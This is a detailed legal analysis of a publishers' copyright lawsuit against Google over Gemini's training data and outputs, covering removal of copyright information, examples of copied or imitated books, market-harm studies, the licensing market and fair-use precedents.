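Judge Chhabria's reasoning makes that difficult too. The authors had also accused Meta of sharing their books with other users of a file-sharing network while it downloaded them. He said that CMI in Llama's output might have revealed what Meta trained on, but not that Meta had shared the files. Similarly, a copyright page in Gemini's output could show that Google had trained on a novel, but not that the file came from Play Books.

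### Intention in the 2026 ruling

Google's most useful recent precedent is *Beaulier v. Meta*, which Judge Charles Breyer decided in Northern California in August 2026. Austin Beaulier, an artist, had put his 3D models online with licence terms and a machine-readable "NoAI" tag. He accused Meta of removing the terms and the tag when it turned the 3D models into training data.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Breyer accepted that the tag and the licence details were copyright management information (CMI) and that Meta had removed them. But he ruled that Beaulier had not plausibly alleged intent, because Meta had put every file through the same conversion to make it usable for training. The loss of CMI was a side effect, much as cropping a photograph into a thumbnail might cut off a signature. MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit,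 but amendment permitted* (2026) reported that Judge Breyer gave Beaulier 21 days to amend his claims.

The ruling would help Google most if general cleaning rules, such as C4's punctuation rule, removed the copyright notices. It would help less if Google's engineers wrote a rule to find and delete copyright pages. The publishers could then almost certainly prove that the deletion was intentional, but they would still have to prove that Google had reason to know it would aid or hide infringement. Their complaint doesn't describe the cleaning software in enough detail to show which kind of rule Google used.

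In a separate appeal, *Doe v. GitHub*, the Ninth Circuit is considering whether section 1202(b) applies only when the copy without CMI is otherwise identical to the original. Programmers brought the case over AI tools that they say produce code like theirs without attribution. The judges seemed sceptical of the programmers' position at the February hearing, according to Miller and Robertson (2026) in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*. The court had not ruled by late May.

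A requirement of identical copies would hurt the programmers more than the publishers. Count IV is mainly about Google's training copies, and removing a novel's copyright page leaves the rest of the text identical. But the publishers could not then use Gemini's paraphrases to support the claim. The decision would bind Judge Lee if the case moves to California, but not Judge Preska if it stays in New York.

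## What Gemini writes and the harm publishers allege

The New York plaintiffs say Google's copying hurt them because Google did not buy the books and articles it copied, it paid no fee for training on them, and Gemini now writes text that competes with them.

None of the publishers' four counts treats Gemini's output itself as infringement. Authors suing OpenAI in the same court argued that ChatGPT's output was a "separate, independent basis" for infringement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025). In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein denied OpenAI's request to dismiss that claim. The publishers may have left out a similar claim because a court would have to compare each output with a particular book, which is hard to do for a class with millions of works.

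Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs say little about the sales they lost when Google did not buy copies, though they argue that legitimate copies were easy to obtain. Those lost sales would amount to roughly the price of one copy of each work, and buying an ebook would not have given Google permission to train on it. The claim of lost sales is also weaker for ebooks from Google Play Books than for books in a web scrape, because Google already had the Google Play files and had no reason to buy them. Any larger loss has to come from unpaid licence fees or from readers who use Gemini instead of buying a book.

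### Copied text

The plaintiffs' best example is Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*. A user asked Gemini for a short table of contents for an economics textbook, without naming Mankiw or his book. Gemini produced chapter titles almost identical to his, in the same order. The user then asked for a section called "Our First Model: The Circular-Flow Diagram", and Gemini produced Mankiw's section nearly word for word. The plaintiffs print about 220 words of Gemini's version, which differ from Mankiw's in only two places apart from an added subheading. For example, Gemini ends a list of economic activities with "and inventing" where Mankiw has "and so on".

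Copyright clearly protects those paragraphs. Whether it protects the table of contents is less certain. Chapter titles are usually too short to protect, but an author's selection and arrangement of topics may qualify. Google could also point out that the user seems to have taken the section title from the book, so a student who had never seen the book might not get the same result.

Another user asked Gemini for Lemony Snicket's children's mystery *"Who Could That Be at This Hour?"* and told it to start at the beginning. Gemini's first three sentences were nearly the same as Snicket's. After that, it wrote its own version of the story, so someone who wanted the real book would still have to buy it.

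### Borrowed characters and plots

A story can infringe copyright without copying any sentences from the original, because the law also protects distinctive characters and detailed plots. Gemini's Snicket story uses Snicket's characters and his invented town, Stain'd-by-the-Sea, which still makes ink although the sea has gone.

When a user asked for a sequel to Turow's *Presumed Innocent*, Gemini wrote nearly 23,000 words about the lawyers Rusty Sabich, Sandy Stern and Tommy Molto. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to authorise sequels and other adaptations. In 2009, a New York judge blocked the US publication of a novel about an elderly Holden Caulfield, the hero of J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. The Second Circuit later set the order aside because the judge had used the wrong test for an injunction, but it agreed that Salinger would probably win on infringement. Anyone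 who sold Gemini's sequel would face a similar risk of liability for infringement.

It is less obvious that Gemini's sequel lost Turow a sale, because it is about a quarter of the length of a typical novel and Turow has written his own sequel, *Innocent*. The plaintiffs also worry that readers will mistake Gemini's version for Turow's work and think less of him. The person who asked for it would know that Gemini wrote it, so that harm depends on someone passing it on or selling it.

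A user asked Gemini for a children's story "inspired by" Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot*. Gemini wrote nearly 8,500 words in 20 chapters, changing the names but keeping much of the plot. In both stories, a robot wakes after a crash, accidentally kills a family of geese and raises the gosling that hatches from the one surviving egg. The robot builds a lodge with a beaver's help, and in winter predators and prey shelter there together. A court could find that copyright protects this sequence of events, though it doesn't protect the general idea of a robot that learns to love.

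The plaintiffs also had Gemini assess the story, and its output included a verdict that publishing the story "would likely constitute copyright infringement". The verdict has very little value as evidence, since a judge or jury would have to compare the two books. But the output also included a list of similarities that anyone can check.

### Summaries

A user asked Gemini for an extended summary of *Innocent* "so that I do not have to buy the book". Gemini wrote about 2,000 words on the characters, the plot and the ending.

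Copyright allows people to describe a novel, but a very detailed retelling can infringe. In 1993, the Second Circuit ruled against the publisher of a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* that recounted the episodes at length. When Judge Stein let the authors' claim over ChatGPT's output continue, he used as an example a summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, which he thought a jury could find similar enough to the novel to infringe. He did not decide whether the summary was fair use.

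OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) responds that ChatGPT's summaries are no different from those anyone can read free online. Google could say the same about Gemini's summary of *Innocent*. Turow might reply that learning the ending spoils a thriller more than most novels, but he would have to explain why Gemini's summary does more damage than the free ones.

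In Cengage's example, Gemini was asked for a study guide to chapter 5 of Stewart's *Calculus* and wrote one that followed the textbook's topics, section titles and methods. Copyright doesn't protect methods of integration, so Cengage would need to show that Gemini copied Stewart's explanations or his arrangement of the material. Cengage does have a believable commercial complaint, because it sells study aids for its own textbooks.

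The plaintiffs offer less evidence of harm to Elsevier. They say Gemini writes imitations of journal articles with invented data and references to papers that do not exist, but they quote no examples of these imitations. Such an imitation could mislead a patient or a student, but it can't replace the original for a researcher who needs the data. Elsevier may lose more if Gemini draws customers away from publishers' own AI research tools.

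### Style

Becky Lomax writes guides to national parks for Hachette's Moon series. She has never written one about Watkins Glen State Park in New York, so a user asked Gemini for an introduction in the style of Lomax and Moon. Gemini produced a chatty guide that advised visitors to arrive at dawn and wear shoes with good grip.

This example is the plaintiffs' weakest under copyright law, which protects neither a writer's style nor facts about waterfalls. Any human writer could publish a similar guide. Gemini headed the text "Moon Guide", which might raise a trademark question, but the plaintiffs make no trademark claim. The example can help them only if a court accepts market dilution, the theory that AI-written works can harm a book's market without copying any protected text.

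### What users really ask for

Apart from the request for an economics textbook, these prompts name the book or author that the user wanted Gemini to copy or imitate. The output from a user who set out to get a substitute for *Innocent* shows what Gemini can do, but the plaintiffs will also need evidence of what its other users do. They say Gemini can produce substitutes for all seventeen of their sample works, but they describe specific outputs for fewer than half.

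OpenAI says that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversation logs, fewer than one in a million, reproduced text from the books in a lawsuit against it, typically a few dozen words. The figure comes from a defendant's court filing and counts only copied text, so it would miss the sequels, imitations and summaries that make up most of the publishers' examples. It also covers only the books in that case, and the proposed class against Google is far larger.

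The New York plaintiffs say Google keeps Gemini's outputs, so they could ask for a similar search during discovery. That search might also help settle whether Google's safeguards work. The plaintiffs call them inadequate and say Gemini encourages people who ask for copyrighted books with replies such as "That's a fantastic idea!"

### Whether readers want AI prose

The plaintiffs say Gemini can write a 100-page murder mystery, set in a quiet seaside town, in 20 minutes for $0.39. They do not give the full request, quote any of the story or say that anyone has read it. The price is believable because a hundred pages is perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 words, and researchers who generated text with an OpenAI model put the cost of 100,000 words at $3.

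In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) mainly tested whether readers like AI prose that imitates acclaimed authors. They paid 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 such authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three AI models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same task, instructions and sample excerpts. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which.

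The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, but the general readers chose the AI passage as better written in 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. The general readers had no clear preference when asked which passage was closer to the author's style.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This time both groups preferred the AI passages. The researchers estimated that a general reader would pick the AI passage for quality 70 per cent of the time, and a trained writer 58 per cent. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The human writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although the AI text would still need a lot of editing to become a novel.

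Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs seem to rely on this experiment, but if so, they misdescribe it. They say readers prefer models trained on copyrighted books to models trained on "more general text datasets". The readers in the experiment never compared one AI passage with another, and the general models were probably trained on many copyrighted books too.

The results still suggest that AI prose can compete with human prose. They are weaker evidence about Gemini, which the researchers did not fine-tune, and about loyal readers of a particular author. Imitators wrote the human passages, so nobody had to choose between an AI version of an author and a new book by that author. A model that can write 450 good words may not be able to write a good novel, though the experiment used models from 2024 and newer ones may do better.

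### AI-written books on Amazon

People are selling AI-written books. The plaintiffs cite a 2026 study of the "Success" category in Amazon's self-help section. PPC Land reports that a company that sells AI-detection software examined 844 books published there over three months in 2025 and found that AI had probably written 77 per cent of them. The company scanned descriptions, author biographies and sample pages rather than whole books, and included only paperbacks with an average rating of at least four stars. The study covers one small Amazon category, and its main finding concerns how many books were on sale, not how many people bought them.

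The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied Amazon's ebooks as a whole in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. New releases rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's summary of their work, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel ran detection software on more than 50,000 titles and found AI text in over half of the 2025 releases. Those books had fewer customer ratings and worse sales ranks than books without AI text, and most had hardly any readers.

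Reimers and Waldfogel's other main finding favours Google. They conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were already publishing before language models became common. These authors have released more books since 2023, and their output of books without AI text has held steady. Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated that AI books made readers about 7 per cent better off in 2025. In a later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they call the gain modest and give no figure in their summary.

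But an author can publish more books and still earn less from each. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used daily sales figures, which are better evidence on that point. They ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and classed a book as substantially AI-written if the software flagged more than a quarter of its text.

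Such books made up 20 per cent of the sample but only 12.1 per cent of sales in the period around their launch. Their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well, and the most successful sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon took its share.

The researchers emphasise that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. This gap is less striking than it sounds because their sample contains only books released since the start of 2023, so each later quarter includes more old titles, and most books sell best when they are new. A fairer measure is revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days on sale. For books with no detected AI text, the average fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025.

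AI may be part of the reason. Books without AI text also held fewer of the top sales ranks in genres where AI text was more common. In fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived latest and was least common, average launch revenue for books without it rose by 35 per cent. But the study was observational, and average launch revenue rose in 2024, even as AI books multiplied, before it fell. Other changes in what readers wanted could explain some of the decline. Holloway, who writes for the Alliance of Independent Authors, mentions a novelist, Jess Michaels, whose sales dropped sharply as ChatGPT improved, but one author's experience cannot show whether AI was the cause.

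Google's lawyers could also ask where the sales figures came from. One of the "Big Five" US publishers, a group that includes Hachette, supplied them, but Chakrabarty and colleagues do not name the company.

The plaintiffs' larger problem is connecting any of this to Gemini. None of the three Amazon studies shows which AI tool wrote which book. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 survey in which 85 per cent of authors who used AI used ChatGPT. Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs quote people who say they wrote books with Gemini, but they neither show that those books sold nor give sales figures for their own titles. Falling revenue from self-published romances is some evidence about Hachette's novels, but almost none about calculus textbooks or *The Lancet*.

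In 2026 Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it.

### The market for training licences

Lost licence fees are easier to measure than lost readers, because some publishers already sell AI companies the right to train on their books and articles. The academic publisher Wiley made $23 million from AI licences in its 2024 financial year, about $40 million in 2025 and $49 million in 2026, as Hershberger (2026) reported in *Wiley Expects AI Sales to Multiply*. Most of the 2026 total still came from one-off deals. Only $8 million was recurring revenue, which Wiley expects to double or triple in the following year.

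One Wiley deal, worth $20 million, included other publishers' work, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). Wiley also partnered with Anthropic to bring AI into academic research. *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing* (Hershberger, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Bloomsbury began asking authors of its older academic and professional books whether they wanted to take part in AI licensing.

Trade publishers, who sell books to general readers, have moved more slowly. HarperCollins was the first large one to make a deal, in 2024, for a limited number of older non-fiction titles. According to The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI*, the author and the publisher would each receive $2,500 per book for a three-year licence. Authors could refuse, and some did, including Daniel Kibblesmith, who wrote that he would "probably do it for a billion dollars" (Fortune, 2024).

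Britain's Publishers Association found that publishers had licensed work for computer analysis for a decade and for AI training since 2023, according to UKSG's *Content Superpower* (2026). The association expected the number of publishers selling AI licences to almost double in 2026, according to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*. Some of the growth comes from licences that let an AI system look up a publisher's text while answering a question, a different use from training.

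American publishers are making the same case in court. In the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), three trade groups told a California judge that a working market for AI licences exists and is growing. In an earlier brief supporting the music publisher Concord against Anthropic, the association and the Authors Guild argued that unlicensed training interferes with such deals (Publishers Weekly, 2026). These groups have an obvious interest in saying there is a market, but Wiley's revenue supports their claim.

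The evidence is strongest for academic publishing, which helps Elsevier and Cengage. It is weaker for fiction because none of these deals clearly covers a novelist like Turow.

Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs say Google also licenses training material from the Associated Press, the discussion site Reddit and the image library Shutterstock, and is negotiating with at least 20 more news publishers. These deals show that Google will pay for some content, but none of them is for books. The Associated Press deal, announced in January 2025, was for a feed of current news to improve Gemini's answers, which Google could not have got from an old web scrape.

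The plaintiffs also mention a €250 million fine in France, which they say Google received for breaking a promise not to train on news articles without permission or payment. That overstates the decision. The French competition authority imposed the fine in March 2024, largely over how Google had negotiated payments to news publishers, though it also criticised Google for using their articles to train Bard without telling them.

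### What the fees pay for

An AI company may buy a licence to get files that are not on the open web, to receive regular updates, or to avoid a lawsuit. Paying to settle a doubtful claim does not mean admitting that the claim was good. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), by a copyright scholar at Emory University, argues on these grounds in the OpenAI cases that licences which grant access or avoid litigation do not prove that a broader market exists.

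Elsewhere, Sag argues that the best-known deals cover a tiny fraction of the text that leading models need. He accepts that companies will pay for access to a few large and valuable collections, such as Reddit, but thinks nobody could license the trillions of tokens that training requires.

That argument is strong for the web, where millions of people own the text, but weaker for books and journals. Elsevier can license a huge collection of articles in one contract, and Wiley's $20 million deal shows that one publisher can sell other publishers' work alongside its own. Trade books are harder to license because authors may have to agree one at a time, as they did at HarperCollins, but this only makes licensing slower and more expensive.

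Sag's point about access may be more useful to Google. Wiley's customers may have paid partly for clean files that were hard to get elsewhere. Google already had such files from publishers who sold ebooks through Google Play Books, so it may have needed only permission. The publishers can answer that permission is what they sell, and that Google got the files free under agreements made for another purpose. The licensing deals do not establish whether Google needed that permission.

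The federal government raised a different objection in a September filing in the OpenAI cases, warning that if developers had to pay for licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them (United States, 2026). At HarperCollins's price, a three-year licence for a million books would cost $5 billion, though a buyer on that scale would expect a discount. Google could presumably pay, since its parent took in more than $100 billion in a single quarter of 2025. But other courts could apply the same reasoning to smaller developers.

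## Whether the copying is fair use

Google is likely to rely on fair use against each of the first three counts. Three cases about AI training are the best guide to how a judge might treat that defence, though none of them involved Google. In 2025, two judges in California accepted it from Anthropic and Meta, and a judge in Delaware rejected it from Ross Intelligence, a legal research company. *The Fair Use Triangle* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, October 2025) described the law as "nuanced, if not conflicted".

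On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the decision against Ross. It was the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, but Ross's system, unlike Gemini, did not generate text. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein was still considering OpenAI's fair use defence in late October.

### The appeal over a legal search engine

Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy. Ross wanted to win customers from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarises.

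To teach its software which passages answered which questions, Ross had contractors write about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found that Ross had indisputably copied 2,243 headnotes.

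Judge Bibas had planned in 2023 to let a jury decide whether this was fair use, but he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. Ross wanted him to give more weight to earlier cases that excused copying as a hidden step towards a new product. Taft's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training on Copyrighted Content Infringes Copyright* notes that he relied instead on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on transformative use. He also counted against Ross the possible harm to a market for AI training data.

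On appeal, Ross pointed out that its customers never saw a headnote. The Third Circuit accepted that this made a slight difference, but it looked at the training's purpose. Ross used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find the law. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

The court also thought Ross did not need the headnotes, because it could have written its own questions from millions of free opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross had taken only about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work. It counted the headnotes' largely factual content slightly in Ross's favor. It decided the market factor for Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a replacement for Westlaw.

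Copyright owners and their critics disagree about how far the decision reaches. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the owners' view. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), called the ruling a disservice to fair use and thought the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

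The Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross's software wrote nothing new. The court isn't hostile to fair use in general. Stanford's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* describes another appeal in which the same court refused to stop a company from publishing technical standards that had become part of the law.

The ruling's treatment of necessity may matter most to Google. Google could have trained Gemini on public-domain books, as Ross could have used free opinions. But Google could cite its own finding that models trained on public-domain books alone did worse, and argue that it needed the newer books. The publishers could answer that Google needed a licence for those books, and that its engineer's remark about not doing deals for data it already had suggests it copied them more for convenience than out of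 necessity.

### Anthropic's bought and pirated books

Judge William Alsup's ruling of 23 June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the closest precedent for the way the publishers divided their case. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It put the downloaded and scanned books into a central library that it meant to keep indefinitely, and trained its language model, Claude, on books chosen from that library.

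Judge Alsup considered the training and the library separately. He found the training highly transformative, comparing Claude to a reader who studies other people's books to write something different. The three authors who sued had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, and he said they would have had a different case if it had.

Anthropic had copied whole books, but Judge Alsup accepted that training required a great deal of text. According to IPWatchdog's *Training Data on Trial* (2025), it mattered that Claude did not expose the books to users. The plaintiffs also had no evidence that Claude had reduced their sales.

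He approved the scans of the purchased books because Anthropic had paid for each printed copy and replaced it with a digital one, so it ended up with no more copies than it had bought. It also kept the scans inside the company.

Judge Alsup ruled, however, that the pirated part of Anthropic's library was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, each download took the place of a sale, and the company kept some of them after deciding not to use them for training. He also doubted that a company could excuse a pirated download even if it used the book for training at once and then deleted it. Anthropic won on training but still faced a trial over the pirated library copies, which it avoided by settling.

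The authors also argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Judge Alsup did not think copyright protected them from such competition. He said their complaint was no different from objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works.

### Meta's win and the idea of market dilution

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* but rejected Judge Alsup's comparison between training AI and teaching children to write. He reasoned that a teacher who uses a book to teach writing doesn't create a machine that can produce an enormous number of competing works. He accused Alsup of brushing aside the most important part of the fair use test.

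Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Meta had considered spending up to $100 million on licences before it downloaded the pirated copies. Judge Chhabria agreed with Judge Alsup that the training was highly transformative. People read a novel for pleasure or instruction, whereas they use Llama for all kinds of tasks, such as drafting emails (Taft's *Two Federal Judges Rule In Separate Cases*).

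The authors made two arguments about harm, and both failed. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but it never produced more than 50 words from any of them, even under prompts designed to extract text. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Judge Chhabria thought this argument was circular, because authors can lose a fee only if they had a right to charge it, and he was deciding whether they had that right.

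He thought a third argument, market dilution, could have won. He reasoned that even if AI-written novels copy no protected text, the harm they cause still results from copying, because the company used the originals to build a product that competes with them. He expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases, even when the training was highly transformative.

But the authors suing Meta had barely raised the theory and offered no meaningful evidence for it. Judge Chhabria wrote that he "had no choice" but to rule for Meta and that "the consequences of this ruling are limited", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI's Fair Use Defense*. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) pointed out that he had asked at the hearing about a flood of AI-written books, so the authors' lawyers had some warning.

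Judge Chhabria's remarks about dilution were not necessary to the result, so even a court that respects the ruling can ignore them. They also fit some of the New York plaintiffs better than others. He doubted that AI-written books would do much harm to Agatha Christie, but thought they could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Turow is closer to Christie, but Hachette publishes many less famous writers, and the proposed class would include many more.

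The judges also disagreed about pirated copies. Judge Chhabria assessed downloading by its final purpose, which was training, rather than as a separate use. The pirate source could still count against Meta, for example if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate libraries stay in business, but the authors had no evidence of that. He left open their claim that Meta had shared books with others while downloading them.

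### The Copyright Office and its critics

The US Copyright Office took a similar view six weeks before Judge Chhabria, in a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025. It accepted that training a model on a large and varied body of work will often be transformative, but thought this depended on what the developer then did with the model.

The Copyright Office placed non-commercial research at one end of a range, as likely to be fair use if the resulting model can't reproduce the works. At the other end, a company is unlikely to succeed with a fair use defence if it copies novels from pirate sites to produce competing work when it could reasonably have bought a licence. The Office also rejected the comparison with human learning, because a person remembers a book imperfectly while a computer starts with an exact copy.

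Gemini falls somewhere in the middle of that range. Google sells it, and it writes fiction on request, but it also does many things a book can't. The publishers would have to show that Google got the books unlawfully and that it could have licensed them. The possibility of licensing would be easier to show for textbooks and journals than for novels.

The Office endorsed the market dilution theory but admitted that it was entering "uncharted territory". Its report does not bind any court, though a judge may find it persuasive, as the New York plaintiffs probably hope. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both had the report available but disagreed with each other.

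Matthew Sag takes a very different view in a brief he offered to Judge Stein in the OpenAI cases on 29 October 2026, in support of neither side. He argues that the rulings for Anthropic and Meta followed a principle courts have applied for twenty years. Under that principle, a company may make technical copies that do not communicate the author's expression to a new audience, unless they do significant harm to the market. Sag cites decisions that allowed a company to copy student essays to detect plagiarism, and a games company to copy a rival's code to learn how its console worked.

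Sag thinks that market dilution is a collective harm and that copyright, which gives rights to individual owners, is a poor way to deal with it. This argument has some merit. If Google had left *Innocent* out of Gemini's training data, Gemini could probably still write just as many legal thrillers, so it is hard to say that copying that particular book harmed the market for it.

But the same reasoning would excuse a company that copied every thriller in the country, since it could make the same argument about each one. The Supreme Court has told judges to ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, which gives the publishers a way to add the harms together. They would still have to explain why competition from a book that copies no protected expression counts as harm. Judge Alsup's position on that question is simpler, because copyright law is normally meant to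 encourage new books.

Sag also wants judges to assess a model by what it produces under realistic conditions. That would weaken the Harry Potter experiment as evidence, because the researchers had to adjust Gemini's settings. It would have less effect on the publishers' example from Mankiw's textbook, which began with a simple request for a table of contents.

### Which decisions bind the judge

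A trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges, so Judge Preska can disagree with both California rulings, as could Judge Lee if she receives the case. Both judges must follow the Supreme Court and their own appeals courts, but not the Third Circuit's decision.

*Warhol* applies in both places. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol made a series of pictures from it. In 2016 Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that this license was not transformative, because the foundation and Goldsmith both sold pictures of Prince to illustrate stories about him. The Court ruled only on that license, not on other uses the foundation might make of the picture.

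Under *Warhol*, a court should judge each use separately, and Google needs a good reason to copy when its product serves the same purpose as the original. Both points help the publishers, but the case is less useful against Gemini as a whole, because Gemini also writes code and answers questions about the weather. A judge would have to decide whether to compare a calculus textbook with everything Gemini does or only with the study guides it writes.

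Judge Preska would also have to follow *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 decision on Google Books. It supports Google's argument that a company may copy whole books for a transformative purpose, but it relied on strict limits on what readers could see.

In September 2024 the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, decided *Hachette v. Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, had scanned printed books and lent the scans online, usually to one reader at a time for each printed copy. Hachette and three other publishers sued. The court ruled that lending the scans was not transformative, because people used them to read the books. The Archive argued that the publishers had not proved they lost sales. The court answered that the Archive had to prove its fair use defence, and that a free copy would obviously compete with one for sale.

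That decision would help the publishers if Gemini gives readers a real substitute for a book. It would help them much less in arguing market dilution, since nobody can assume that a new AI-written thriller replaces *Innocent* the way a free copy does. It also makes Judge Alsup's approval of Anthropic's scans a less certain guide in New York, though Anthropic did not lend its scans to anyone.

The publishers' best precedent on stockpiling may be *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 Second Circuit decision. A scientist at the oil company Texaco had photocopied articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* and kept them in his files for possible use. Texaco subscribed to the journal, so it held the originals lawfully. The court still ruled against the company, partly because publishers had begun to sell licences for photocopying.

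If the case moves to California, Judge Lee would have to follow the Ninth Circuit instead. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), that court allowed a games company to copy Sega's code because the company had no other way to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), it allowed Google to show small versions of photographs in its image search, even though some came from websites that had posted them illegally. Google would cite *Perfect 10* against the web scrape claim, since its crawler and Common Crawl's copy pages without checking who owns them.

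California's advantage for Google is therefore less clear than it seems. Google would gain the image search decision as precedent, and *Texaco* and *Internet Archive* would not bind the court, but neither would Google's own victory over the Authors Guild. Judge Lee could still adopt the reasoning in that case. She would also be free to follow either Judge Alsup or Judge Chhabria, and Google might much prefer one to the other.

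### The purpose of each kind of copy

Google's strongest argument concerns the copies it made while training Gemini. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about much else, but both found that training a language model was highly transformative. Google turns a novel into lists of token numbers that nobody reads, and uses them to build a program that can do thousands of other things.

*Ross* supports the publishers' argument for some of their works. Thomson Reuters used its headnotes to train its own search tool, and Ross used them to train a competing one. If Elsevier trains research tools on its articles, it can argue that Gemini competes with those tools in the same way. Cengage can point to the study guide for *Calculus*, which serves the same purpose as the study aids Cengage sells. Hachette will have a harder time making this argument about a guidebook to Glacier National Park, which has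 a much narrower purpose than Gemini.

The copies Google took from Google Books, Play Books and Scholar raise a harder question, because judges could describe the purpose of adding them to a collection of text in different ways. Judge Chhabria would probably say that Google collected the text for training, so the collecting has the same purpose as the training. Judge Alsup would ask whether Google had built a library for general use. Anthropic lost before him partly because it kept pirated books it had decided not to use for training.

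So far the publishers have not described a library like that at Google. They allege that Google stockpiled books and did not train on all of them, but they do not say what it did with the rest. If discovery shows that Google copied a million ebooks and soon deleted the ones it did not want, a court may see the copying as ordinary preparation, but keeping them all in case they became useful would look more like what Texaco's scientist did when he copied articles and filed them for later.

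Google can describe its 2019 download of web text as research into training methods. The Copyright Office considered non-commercial research more likely to be fair use, but Google is a company, and two years later it used the same dataset to train LaMDA. A court could accept the original download and still object to that later use.

### The works and how much Google copied

The second factor, the nature of the work, depends on the book itself, however Google got it. It favours Turow and Hachette more than Elsevier, whose articles report facts. Meta tried to avoid this factor by arguing that a model learns only patterns of language, which nobody owns. Judge Chhabria rejected that argument because people express their ideas through word choice, word order and syntax. Even so, judges rarely let this factor decide a case.

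Google copied whole books for training, so the third factor would normally count against it. But the Second Circuit said in 2015 that how much of the work the public can see matters most. Anthropic and Meta could both say their users saw almost none of the copied text. The Harry Potter experiment weakens Google's position, although Google could argue that one famous novel should not decide the question for millions of works.

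How much of each stockpiled book Google could fairly copy depends on why it made the copies. If stockpiling was a necessary step in training, Google needed complete books. It can't give that reason for any books it never used, and even one complete copy of each may have been more than it needed.

The web scrape may contain only parts of a book, because Google's cleaning rules deleted many lines and pages. This could help Google unless the remaining parts include long passages. The Third Circuit was not swayed by the tiny share of Westlaw that Ross had copied.

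### Harm to the market

The fourth factor will probably matter most in the claim about training. The publishers are likely to offer far more evidence on it than the authors in the California cases did, and have already pleaded market dilution. But they haven't yet connected lost sales to Gemini, and a judge who agrees with Judge Alsup would not let them rely on dilution.

The Google Books decision makes dilution harder to argue in New York. In that case the Second Circuit disregarded sales that were lost because a snippet revealed an unprotected fact. Google can argue that courts should also disregard sales lost to a new novel that uses only the conventions of its genre. The publishers can reply that a snippet takes one reader away from one book, and that the court never considered a machine that writes whole novels.

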